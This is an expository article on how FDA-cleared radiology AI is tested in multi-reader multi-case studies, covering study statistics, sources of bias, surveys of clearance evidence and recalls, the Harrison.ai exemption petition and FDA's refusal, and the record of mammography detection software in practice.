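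Investigators who want to score whether readers locate lesions correctly can use a free-response study. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025) describes a reader marking as many suspicious places as necessary, or none, and giving each a confidence rating. A mark that matches a lesion in the reference standard is a true positive, and any other mark is a false positive. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots sensitivity against the number of false positives per set of images. The AI's maker has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, since a loose rule counts near misses as true positives. The rule could require a certain overlap between the marked and reference outlines, or that the mark's centre fall inside the lesion.

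FDA recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as AUC, as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Overjet's study shows why the secondary results matter. Nineteen dentists looked for dark areas around tooth roots on 379 X-rays, about half of which had them. According to Innolitics, the dentists' AUC increased and their sensitivity rose by 13.6 percentage points, but their specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%.

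Whether these changes are worthwhile depends on how common abnormal images are and what a dentist does after a false alarm. The changes might look worthwhile when half the images are abnormal, but if only 100 of 1,000 images were abnormal, they would mean about 14 more correct detections and 64 more false alarms.

A study that tests many secondary outcomes is also more likely to find a significant difference by chance. Van Winkel and colleagues therefore tested theirs in a fixed order, and only if the main result was significant. Average AUC, the main result, rose significantly with the software, from 0.833 to 0.863, a gain of 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.049). Sixteen of the 18 radiologists did better with the software. Average reading time fell from 41 to 36 seconds, sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 79.2%, and specificity was about the same.

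### Limits on reusing test cases

Good test cases are expensive, so software makers want to reuse them. But with reuse, software, and sometimes readers, can gradually become tuned to one set of images. If a company tries ten versions of a program on the same 240 cases and submits the best, part of that version's lead will be due to luck on those cases.

If a maker wants to test only a new style of mark and has not changed the algorithm, FDA may accept a study that reuses the same cases with new readers who know nothing about the earlier results. If the maker has retrained the algorithm or built a new one, FDA encourages a test on newly collected cases.

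Makers who still want to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing database and limit how many times each case can appear. They should keep the images and detailed results away from the developers, log every access, and recruit new readers for each study. They should also report performance on old and new cases separately. If the software does much better on the old cases, it was probably tuned to them. These precautions would be a heavier burden for a model updated every few months than for one that stays the same for years.

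### Why both readers and cases are treated as random

A maker wants to know how its product will affect radiologists and patients beyond those in the study. The study's readers might by chance be unusually receptive to the software, or its cases might suit the software unusually well. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) statistics account for both possibilities by treating readers and cases as random samples from larger populations.

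Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many more cases a study needs if its conclusion is to apply to other readers and other cases. They used data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of MRI. A similar study with five readers would need 213 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. It would need only 166 if the investigators treated the cases as fixed, but the conclusion would then apply only to those cases. It would need 126 if they treated the readers as fixed, but the conclusion would then apply only to those five readers.

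Neither shortcut is good enough for software on general sale. FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both readers and cases. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, to generalise to both other readers and other cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes that advice to explain its choice of 17 readers, who read 500 cases. Studies are typically smaller, with 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023).

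### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The most widely used analysis builds on a method that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. It describes the AUC of reader *j* in condition *i* (with or without the software) as a sum:

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ̂ᵢⱼ is the measured AUC, μ is the overall average and τᵢ is the average effect of the condition. Rⱼ is how much better or worse the reader is than the average reader. The interaction term (τR)ᵢⱼ accounts for the software helping some readers more than others. εᵢⱼ is measurement error, which arises because the study uses a particular sample of cases and because readers may give a different answer when they see the same image again.

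The study is trying to estimate the difference between the two values of τ, which is the average gain from the software. When investigators subtract each reader's unaided AUC from the aided one, μ and Rⱼ cancel. Differences in general skill therefore add no uncertainty to the gain, which is a big advantage of having each reader work in both conditions. The remaining uncertainty depends on five quantities:

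- σ²TR is the variance of the interaction. It equals half the variance of the readers' true gains, meaning the gains they would show over a very large number of cases.
- σ²ε is the variance of the measurement error in one reader's AUC in one condition.
- Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two conditions. It is positive if a set of cases that is easy for the reader without the software is also easy with it.
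- Cov2 is the covariance between two different readers' errors in the same condition.
- Cov3 is the covariance between two different readers' errors in different conditions.

One reader's measured gain has variance 2(σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1). Any two readers' gains have covariance 2(Cov2 − Cov3), because both people read the same cases. Averaging the gains of *r* readers gives the formula that Hillis and Schartz use to plan studies:

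Variance of the mean AUC difference = (2/r)[σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The formula is easier to interpret after some rearrangement:

(2/r)[σ²TR + σ²ε − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3)] + 2(Cov2 − Cov3)

Adding readers shrinks the first part but not the second, which doesn't contain *r*. If the test set happens to include many nodules that the software marks especially well, all the readers will benefit, and the measured gain will be inflated even with a hundred readers.

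### A worked example

The following values are invented for illustration: σ²TR = 0.0002, σ²ε = 0.0010, Cov1 = 0.0006, Cov2 = 0.0005 and Cov3 = 0.0004. With this σ²TR, about 95% of readers would have true gains within 0.04 of the average. If the average gain were 0.04, some readers would gain almost nothing from the software and others nearly 0.08.

With 12 readers, the variance is (2/12)[0.0002 + 0.0010 − 0.0006 + 11 × 0.0001], or about 0.00028. The standard error is its square root, about 0.017. A measured gain of 0.04 would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

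That makes a gain of 0.04 detectable, but not reliably. Even if the true gain is 0.04, the measured gain will sometimes be smaller, and the formula implies that the study would reach significance only about 65% of the time. For the customary 80% power, the true gain would have to be just under 0.05.

| Study | Variance of the mean gain | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
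| 12 readers | 0.00028 | 0.017 | 65% |
| 24 readers, same cases | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 73% |
| 12 readers, twice as many cases | 0.00016 | 0.013 | 88% |

Doubling the number of readers reduces the standard error only slightly, because it halves the first part of the rearranged formula, from 0.00008 to 0.00004, but leaves the second part at 0.0002. Even with an unlimited number of readers, the standard error would not fall below 0.014.

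Doubling the cases works better because σ²ε and the three covariances all come from the sampling of cases and are roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. All four halve, which brings the second part down to 0.0001. σ²TR stays the same, since more cases don't make the readers more alike.

This result depends on the gap between Cov2 and Cov3, which is 10% of σ²ε in the example. The gap was 13% in the aorta data, but it ranged only from about −2% to 1.4% in 20 earlier comparisons that Hillis and Schartz cite. If the gap were zero and the other values stayed the same, doubling the readers would halve the variance, while doubling the cases would cut it by only a third. Makers therefore need a pilot study, or data from a similar product, to tell whether to add readers or cases.

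Extra cases can't always make up for a shortage of readers. In the calculations from the aorta data, a study with six readers needed 170 cases and one with eight needed 134. With three readers, even 2,000 cases were not enough, because it is hard to estimate how much readers vary from only three of them.

Investigators can also give each reader different cases. Chance differences between the cases then average out across readers, so each reader can do less work. But the study needs more cases in total, and each needs a reference standard. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) calculated that showing a computer model performed similarly to human readers would require four people to read at least 640 cases, 160 each, with no overlap.

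Small studies can detect only large effects. The plan for *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* called for 10 readers and 54 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.095, which is more than three times the gain in the Transpara study. The QuantX study had 19 readers and 111 cases, compared with 18 readers and 240 cases for Transpara, and the confidence interval for its gain was more than twice as wide. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the formula would predict this pattern.

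### Chest-CAD: 24 physicians and 238 X-rays

Imagen Technologies' Chest-CAD is FDA-cleared detection software for chest X-rays. It draws boxes around suspicious areas and assigns each to one of eight categories, including lungs, bones and hardware (such as implanted devices). This coverage is unusually broad for such software. Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues reported the Chest-CAD reader study in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (2024).

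Six radiologists and 18 physicians from emergency, family and internal medicine read 238 cases with and without the software. They had no information about the patients beyond the images. The reference standard was the majority opinion of expert radiologists, with three opinions per case in each category.

| | Without Chest-CAD | With Chest-CAD |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all physicians | 0.773 | 0.874 |
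| AUC, radiologists | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| AUC, internal medicine physicians | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| Sensitivity, all physicians | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| Specificity, all physicians | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Median reading time, radiologists | 69.5 seconds | 67.5 seconds |
| Median reading time, other physicians | 107 seconds | 98.5 seconds |

All 24 physicians had a higher AUC with the software. The share of abnormalities they missed fell by about 41%, and specificity rose slightly, so they were not simply calling more images abnormal. The difference in reading time was significant only for the physicians who were not radiologists.

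Chest-CAD's headline gain of 0.101 has a reported 95% confidence interval of 0.101 to 0.102, which is implausibly narrow. The Transpara study had almost the same number of cases and only six fewer readers, yet its interval was nearly 40 times as wide. The Chest-CAD interval almost certainly doesn't account for how the result could vary with other readers or other cases. The benefit is probably real, since a gain of 0.101 would be significant even with a standard error several times that of the Transpara study, but its size is much less certain than the interval implies.

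Anderson and colleagues found that internal medicine physicians improved more than any other specialty, with a rise in AUC of 0.095. The overall gain of 0.101 must come from a different calculation, because an average across the specialties can't be higher than the largest gain among them. For a radiology department, the radiologists' gain of 0.035 is more relevant, and it is close to the result for Transpara.

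In a standalone test on 20,000 other cases, Chest-CAD reached an AUC of 0.976, far above that of the physicians using it. The comparison is rough because the case sets differed, but the software's standalone accuracy would have been a poor estimate of the physicians' accuracy with it.

### Which way the biases push

FDA names six kinds of bias in retrospective reader studies and discusses some related problems. The direction of these biases often depends on the study. Their effect on the gain in accuracy from using the software matters most, because a bias that changes accuracy equally with and without the software leaves the gain unchanged.

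**Selection bias** arises when the readers or cases don't represent the clinicians and patients the product is for. Software usually looks more useful when the readers are less expert. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, detection software for chest X-rays raised the AUC of physicians outside radiology by 0.090, that of general radiologists by 0.043 and that of chest specialists by 0.026. A maker that tested mostly physicians outside radiology and sold to chest specialists would greatly overstate the benefit. Unrepresentative cases can raise or lower the measured gain, and FDA recommends random or consecutive sampling to reduce this bias.

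**Spectrum bias** is a form of selection bias in which a study leaves out a whole type of patient. Without people who have scarred lungs or previous surgery, the software has fewer chances to make false marks, so the result will probably be too favourable. The study will underestimate the software's benefit if it leaves out subtle disease that the software would have helped readers find.

Stress testing has the opposite problem, because it includes too many difficult cases. FDA points out that this increases the gain if the software helps most with those cases, which may have happened with Transpara. It could also reduce the gain if the software performs poorly on the same images that readers find difficult.

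**Context bias** comes from enrichment. Readers who know or guess that a quarter of the patients have cancer may look harder and recall more people, which raises their sensitivity and lowers their specificity, with or without the software. The effect on the gain from the software is less clear, but readers who look harder miss fewer cancers that the software could find, which would tend to shrink the gain.

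In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, breast specialists' average specificity was slightly lower on a set of mammograms with an unusual ratio of abnormal to normal cases, which the investigators attributed to the specialists' alertness to cancer. One partial remedy is to hide the exact ratio from readers, as in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, where the readers knew that the investigators had added cancers but not how many.

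Enrichment more predictably raises the share of positive results that are correct. About one in three of the pneumothorax detector's flags were correct, but nine in ten would be if half the patients had a pneumothorax. FDA therefore wants makers to correct such figures using an outside estimate of how common the disease is.

**Imperfect reference standard bias** occurs when some of the answers treated as correct are wrong. If the errors are random, they make readers look less accurate in both conditions and usually shrink the measured gain. For example, if a panel overlooks a small nodule that the software marks and the reader accepts, the study would count the reader's correct answer as a false positive.

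Errors that the software shares with the panel have the opposite effect. Chest-CAD was trained on radiologists' labels, and radiologists' opinions were also the reference standard in its reader study. The paper lists 17 radiologists with the same median experience for both tasks. If the two groups were the same people, or had learned the same habits, physicians who followed the software would agree with the panel more often even where the panel was wrong.

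**Verification bias** occurs when some patients have no confirmed diagnosis and the analysis leaves them out. Patients usually have a biopsy because somebody saw something suspicious, so a cancer that the original radiologist missed may never get into the study, even though detection software could help most with such cases. Leaving them out would make unaided readers look more accurate than they are and the software's benefit look smaller. Requiring long follow-up for apparently healthy patients helps to include some of the missed cancers.

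**Reading-order bias** occurs when readers remember cases from an earlier session. If everyone reads without the software first, some of what they remember will help them when they read with it, so the study will overestimate the software's benefit. In the reverse order, they may remember what the software marked, and the study will underestimate the benefit.

The three radiologists in *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound* read every case without the software and then, more than a month later, with it. The gap met FDA's recommendation, but because the reading with software always came second, any benefit from practice counted in the software's favour. A crossover study avoids this by balancing which reading comes first.

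FDA's remaining concern is that readers in any retrospective study, however well designed, know their answers will not affect patients and may behave differently as a result. If they are careless when reading without the software, it will have more mistakes to correct and the study will overstate its benefit. If they examine its marks more sceptically than they would on a busy shift, the study will underestimate how often they accept a wrong mark. The only way to find out is to observe clinicians using the software on real patients.

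## How much evidence the cleared devices had

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears, and several research groups have used these summaries to study how makers tested their AI. Their headline figures range from 0.2% to more than half of all devices, mainly because each group counted something different.

### Counting the tests

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, came closest to counting reader studies. They found submission documents for 717 of the 723 radiology devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and June 2024. Of these, 56 (8%) had a test with a "human-in-the-loop", 208 (29%) had clinical testing, and 33 (5%) had prospective testing, in which investigators collect new data instead of using existing images. Six devices had all three.

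Sivakumar and colleagues also describe the 56 devices as tested with "any human operator". This category is broader than reader studies, so the number of true reader studies could be even lower. "Clinical testing" is harder to interpret. At least 12 of the 33 prospective tests did not count as clinical, so the label probably excludes many tests on patient data.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices, from all specialties, on FDA's list at the end of August 2024. They found a "clinical performance study" for 505 of them (56%). For 218 devices (24%) the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for the other 180 they found no information either way.

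This category is much wider. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective tests on stored data, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The summary did not give the design of the other 259, just over half. Windecker and colleagues did not count how many of the studies involved clinicians using the device.

The two groups read many of the same files, but one found clinical testing for 29% of devices and the other found clinical performance studies for 56%. The second survey also included devices outside radiology, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 211 of those devices had a clinical performance study, 294 of the 692 radiology devices (42%) must have had one too. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how each group defined clinical evidence.

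Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter standard of evidence in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked for registered trials of the 1,357 devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, using ClinicalTrials.gov links from FDA's summary pages and a search of the medical literature. They found trials for 34 devices (2.5%). The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of these trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, a stroke or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials.

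A reader study counts for very little by this standard. The Transpara study would fall under indirect measures because its main result was AUC, and retrospective studies usually have no entry in a trial register. The method could also miss trials that began after clearance, since FDA's summary page would not normally link to them. The result matters greatly to a hospital deciding whether a product helps patients, but it does not show how often makers tested their software with readers.

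| Survey | Devices examined | What counted | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | A test with a human in the loop | 56 (8%) |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | The same 717 | Clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 in all specialties, to August 2024 | A clinical performance study, including retrospective ones | 505 (56%) |
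| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 in all specialties, to December 2025 | A registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | The same 1,357 | A registered trial with a patient outcome as its main result | 3 (0.2%) |

The surveys differ on how many devices there are. Sivakumar's team counted 950 in all specialties up to June 2024, more than the 903 that Windecker's team counted up to August. All the surveys depend on a list that FDA compiles mainly by searching its decision summaries for AI-related terms. Lee and Youn point out that the list can miss a device if its summary does not describe the AI prominently.

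### Recalls

If poor testing lets faulty products onto the market, devices with less evidence should have more recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked this for 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They used the FDA's summaries to classify each device's validation as none, retrospective or prospective, and matched the devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices were recalled, many of them more than once, and 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance.

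Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and specialty. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

A bigger difficulty is that many of these devices are machines, such as CT scanners with an AI feature, which may be recalled for mechanical faults that no test of the AI would have found. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took this into account in a new analysis of Windecker's 903 devices. The raw recall rates looked similar to Lee's, at 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But the rate was also 12.1% for products that combined software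 with equipment, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

Once the model included this and other features, the link between missing evidence and recalls was much weaker. Devices with no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted the result as evidence of higher risk because they used a looser threshold, an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

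Missing evidence may be linked to recalls, but the link is less certain than the 2025 study suggested. Neither paper separated reader studies from other kinds of validation. Recalls are also a poor measure of what reader studies test, since a detector that works as designed can still mislead radiologists.

### Rigour and transparency

All these surveys can count only what FDA publishes. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argued in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in September 2025 that critics often confuse rigour, the quality of the testing, with transparency, how much of the testing outsiders can see. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a related preprint, warns that conclusions about rigour may sometimes reflect limited transparency instead.

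Diab and Lotter have developed FDA-cleared devices themselves, so they know the process firsthand but may be inclined to view it favorably. Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* (SaMD is software as a medical device), quotes them as saying that FDA expects test data from multiple clinical sites whose data wasn't used to train the model. They suspect that nearly all AI tools for measuring things on images were tested on clinical data, even when the public summary doesn't report a test.

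That is a suspicion, not a count, but the surveys give some support to the general point. In Windecker's data, 439 of the 903 summaries (49%) either gave no information on whether a clinical study was done or reported one without its design. Even Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers who found only three trials with patient outcomes, accepts the distinction. His team told AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

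Even if a maker tested its device well, a hospital can't judge whether the results apply to its own radiologists and patients unless it can see how many readers took part and which patients the maker excluded. Lotter told Carey that less information becomes public as makers modify a device and submit new versions. The two researchers want a compulsory reporting checklist for 510(k) summaries and a third-party database of validation results.

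Diab and Lotter also think FDA should ask for more rigour in places. For example, they would require reader studies for all AI that reconstructs images or removes noise from them. These products give the radiologist a new image, which is harder to evaluate than a score or a yes-or-no answer, and standalone measurements do not fully capture its diagnostic quality. Software that drafts report text arguably poses much the same problem. For software that helps radiologists, they would continue to accept retrospective studies, and they would require prospective ones only where software interprets images autonomously.

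### Reader studies among detection and diagnosis devices

Many products in the surveys are also of types that never had to show an effect on readers. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the two most common product codes since 2016 were for image management and processing systems, and FDA's special controls for such software do not mention readers. Many other entries are scanners and similar equipment. *AI in imaging* classified 350 AI devices that FDA had authorised in radiology by July 2023 and found that 124 were hardware. Dividing 56 by 717 is therefore a misleading measure of how often makers skipped a reader study that FDA would have wanted.

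*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022) lists 45 AI products for triage, detection or diagnosis that the FDA had authorised by mid-2021, with each product's type and supporting test. Ten had what the paper calls reader study testing. The other 35 had only a standalone test or, for a few updates, no new test results.

Four of the 45 entries were for eye disease or colonoscopy. The other 41 were in radiology, and they divide very unevenly:

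- None of the 31 triage products had a reader study.
- Seven of the 10 detection and diagnosis products did.

The three exceptions were updates to the mammography products Transpara and ProFound AI, which added support for another manufacturer's images. Earlier versions of both products had been tested in reader studies. If versions of the same product are grouped together, all six detection and diagnosis products on the list had at least one reader study.

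| Product | What it looks for | Readers | Cases | AUC without software | AUC with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect | Wrist fractures | 24 | 200 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| FractureDetect | Fractures in 12 parts of the body | 24 | 175 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transpara 1.3 | Breast cancer | 14 | 240 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ProFound AI 2.0 | Breast cancer | 24 | 260 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Transpara 1.6 | Breast cancer | 18 | 240 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
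| MammoScreen | Breast cancer | 14 | 240 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Genius AI Detection | Breast cancer | 17 | 390 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

All seven studies were retrospective, and in each, readers scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher with the software. The uniform success isn't surprising, since a device whose study failed would not have been cleared.

Seventy per cent is far higher than 8%, but it comes from only 10 products, and the list omits at least one other device with a reader study, QuantX. The list also ends about 18 months after the 2020 reclassification gave more makers of detection software a way to avoid a reader study, so the share may have fallen since. Sivakumar and colleagues do not break down their 56 devices in this way. Still, Diab and Lotter appear to be largely right that makers ran reader studies for the device types where the special controls pointed to them, and rarely for others.

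Japan's regulator has differed from FDA in the tests it accepts. Yuba and Iwasaki found no clear relationship in Japan between the type of device and the type of test. Three of the six Japanese detection products for X-ray, CT or MRI had reader studies, and these products looked for lung nodules or brain aneurysms. The other three looked for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on CT scans, and Japan approved them on standalone tests in 2020 and 2021. For software that finds colon polyps during an examination, FDA had a randomised trial of 685 patients, while Japan accepted standalone tests for all its approved products.

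### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which also makes report-drafting software, asked FDA to relax its review of the types of product for which reader studies are most common. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2025), a company that already had a 510(k) clearance for detection or diagnosis software could sell further products of either kind without submitting them to FDA first. A company with a clearance for triage software could do the same with further triage products.

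In return, the company would monitor each product after sale, publish more information about it and sell it only to sites that trained their staff to use it. The special controls would stay in force, so a maker of diagnosis software would still need evidence that its product improved reader performance, but FDA would no longer check that evidence before the product went on sale.

Without a review, the maker could also have decided for itself that a cheaper way of producing evidence than a multi-reader study was good enough. FDA commonly recommends these studies, but the regulations don't explicitly require them, according to a news item from the American College of Radiology.

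Harrison.ai's argument in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* is mainly about delay. The company describes a product that can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings and is available to radiologists in Sydney and London but not in Chicago. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the US by 2033, and says AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may go unread for a long time, and a cancer on it might be found too late.

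The company finds the present system slow and has an obvious reason to want a different one. Its nine FDA clearances cover 13 indications on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. At that rate, it would need about 70 clearances for its 100-finding product. This estimate is rough because one clearance can cover a lot. Chest-CAD's, for example, covers eight broad categories of abnormality.

By law, the petition would have taken effect automatically if FDA had not responded within 180 days of receiving it. FDA asked for comments by 27 February 2026.

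### Comments from radiologists

The two main US radiology societies took different positions on the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed it outright. The American College of Radiology did not say whether FDA should grant it, and focused on the conditions it would want if FDA did.

RSNA (2026) argued that radiology AI can miss a finding or send a case to the wrong place in the queue without anyone noticing, whereas a broken machine usually attracts attention. RSNA also argued that success with one product does not predict success with the next. A company that has trained a good model for mammograms has shown little about its ability to find lung nodules, which occur in different patients and appear on different kinds of image. Even within one field, models often do worse at a new hospital. Because monitoring after sale is still underdeveloped, RSNA thought that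 removing the review would leave almost no independent check on the product.

RSNA did accept that the petition described real problems. It preferred to address them by strengthening change control plans, which let a maker update a cleared product in ways FDA has agreed to in advance, and by letting radiologists as well as vendors report problems.

The American College of Radiology (2026) asked its members for their views, and many worried about who would check the products. Large hospitals might be able to test a new product themselves, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer, and nobody pays radiologists specifically for validation or monitoring. The College wanted performance data on every exempted product to go to an independent national registry, so that each site's results could be compared with national results.

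The College also pointed out that exempted products would have no 510(k) summary. The summaries are the main public source on how a device was tested, though the surveys show they are incomplete. The College asked for a published "model card" to replace them.

Another of the College's conditions was that clearance for a narrow product should not exempt a later product built on a "broad, general-purpose foundation model", unless the new product does a similar specific task. Otherwise a company could get one simple detector cleared and then use that clearance to exempt a product that is much less well understood.

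### FDA's refusal

FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The agency was also concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

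Much of the letter deals with what an earlier clearance proves. FDA said that a clearance is evidence about one device compared with one predicate. It doesn't show that the company will develop its next product equally well, or that the same methods would suit that product. A new indication may need different expertise, case collection methods and reference standards. FDA also objected to grouping detection with diagnosis, because testing whether software can find suspicious places doesn't show whether it can score a lesion that the user has already selected.

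To support this, FDA cited its own records of all the submissions it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one of them on hold at some point, stopping its review until the maker responded to its questions. In each case the reasons included deficiencies in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the submissions came from companies that already had another such product authorised.

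*Closing the AI Innovation Gap* uses the same figure to argue the opposite. The company reasons that if every submission runs into trouble, FDA's expectations must be part of the problem. Its wording differs slightly from Carey's in that it refers to all submissions filed, not just those cleared, and says that most, not all, had testing deficiencies.

The figure is compatible with both arguments. Experienced companies may keep submitting inadequate studies, in which case FDA is catching real faults. Or they may be unable to tell what FDA wants, which would fit Diab and Lotter's complaint that many of its standards are unwritten. It would help to know what the companies had to change, since supplying a missing table is very different from repeating a reader study. Either way, the holds suggest that FDA examines test results more closely than its public summaries show.

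FDA also addressed whether radiologists notice errors. The agency can exempt a type of device if users would readily detect any harmful change in it before anyone was hurt. The petition claimed that radiologists would detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing.

FDA disagreed, saying that for an individual patient there may be no way to know whether the radiologist and the software are right until the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of screening mammography, where a radiologist often can't be certain whether a mark is a true or a false positive without a biopsy.

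The petition's claim is true of some errors. If the software marks a pacemaker as a lung nodule, any radiologist can see the mistake. But detection software is supposed to help most with images on which the radiologist is unsure, and looking again at an ambiguous shadow does not reveal whether the radiologist or the software is right. Monitoring might not pick up the disagreement either. The American College of Radiology observed that radiologists who disagree with the software seldom interrupt their work to report it; they write their own conclusion and go on to the next case.

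The letter was about detection, diagnosis and triage software, but makers of drafting tools rely on a similar claim when they say that a radiologist will review every draft. FDA's answer applies at least as strongly to drafting tools. If a draft calls a faint opacity pneumonia when it is a tumour, the radiologist can check it only against the image and the patient's history, which may fit either diagnosis.

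### Standalone tests as a substitute

FDA suggested that companies could use change control plans to get some of what the petition had asked for. Harrison.ai welcomed this but said it did not solve the main problem, which is the evidence FDA expects for a product with many findings. The company now supports a public comment's proposal to make standalone tests the main evidence "in lieu of MRMC studies". It argues that reader studies are expensive and often unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely check AI output.

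The American College of Radiology, whose members would use the software, partly shared this view. It wrote that if FDA required a product's users to be qualified to read images unaided, studies of reader improvement might become less relevant, and FDA could then consider relying on the software's standalone accuracy.

Both arguments assume that a qualified reader will use accurate output well and reject inaccurate output. Reader studies exist because that assumption may be wrong. Physicians using Chest-CAD were far less accurate than the software alone, though the two were tested on different cases. The dentists who tested Overjet's software were qualified to read X-rays without help, but they raised more false alarms with the software than without it.

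## Whether gains in reader studies carried over to practice

Mammography has the longest record for comparing reader studies with later results in practice. US clinics used ImageChecker and similar detection software on millions of women after 1998, and cancer registries recorded which of them had cancer. The software helped much less in clinics than the early studies had suggested. A recent Swedish trial of newer software had a far better result, but the software was also used in a different way.

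### Early tests of mammography software

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the early evidence for detection software came from laboratory studies, and mostly concerned whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. Some researchers also tested the radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old screening mammograms with and without software. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women who later had an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was read as normal.

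The radiologists found 32.2% of the cancers without the software and 42.1% with it. Both figures are low because screening had already missed all of these cancers. False alarms rose too, from 16.9% to 23.9% of the readings of healthy women. Across all 19 radiologists' readings, the software led to 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones.

Radiologists in this test raised two false alarms for each additional cancer they found, which would be a good trade-off if it held in practice. At an ordinary screening clinic, the same rates would lead to about 140 false alarms for each additional cancer, because roughly one in 200 women there has cancer, compared with a quarter of the women in the test. Among 1,000 women at such a clinic, five of them with cancer, radiologists would find about half a cancer more and recall about 69 more healthy women.

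### ImageChecker in US clinics, 1998–2002

Fenton and colleagues found that radiologists at community mammography facilities were less accurate overall with detection software, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Their data covered 222,135 women and 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities started using ImageChecker during the study, which let the researchers compare the same clinics before and after.

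| Seven facilities | Before ImageChecker | After ImageChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. An FDA medical officer had warned before the approval that the system could mark many additional mammograms, so the extra recalls were partly predictable. The researchers estimated that the software caused about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. The recall estimate is close to the 140 false alarms implied by the laboratory figures, but the match is partly luck because the laboratory cancers were unusually hard to see.

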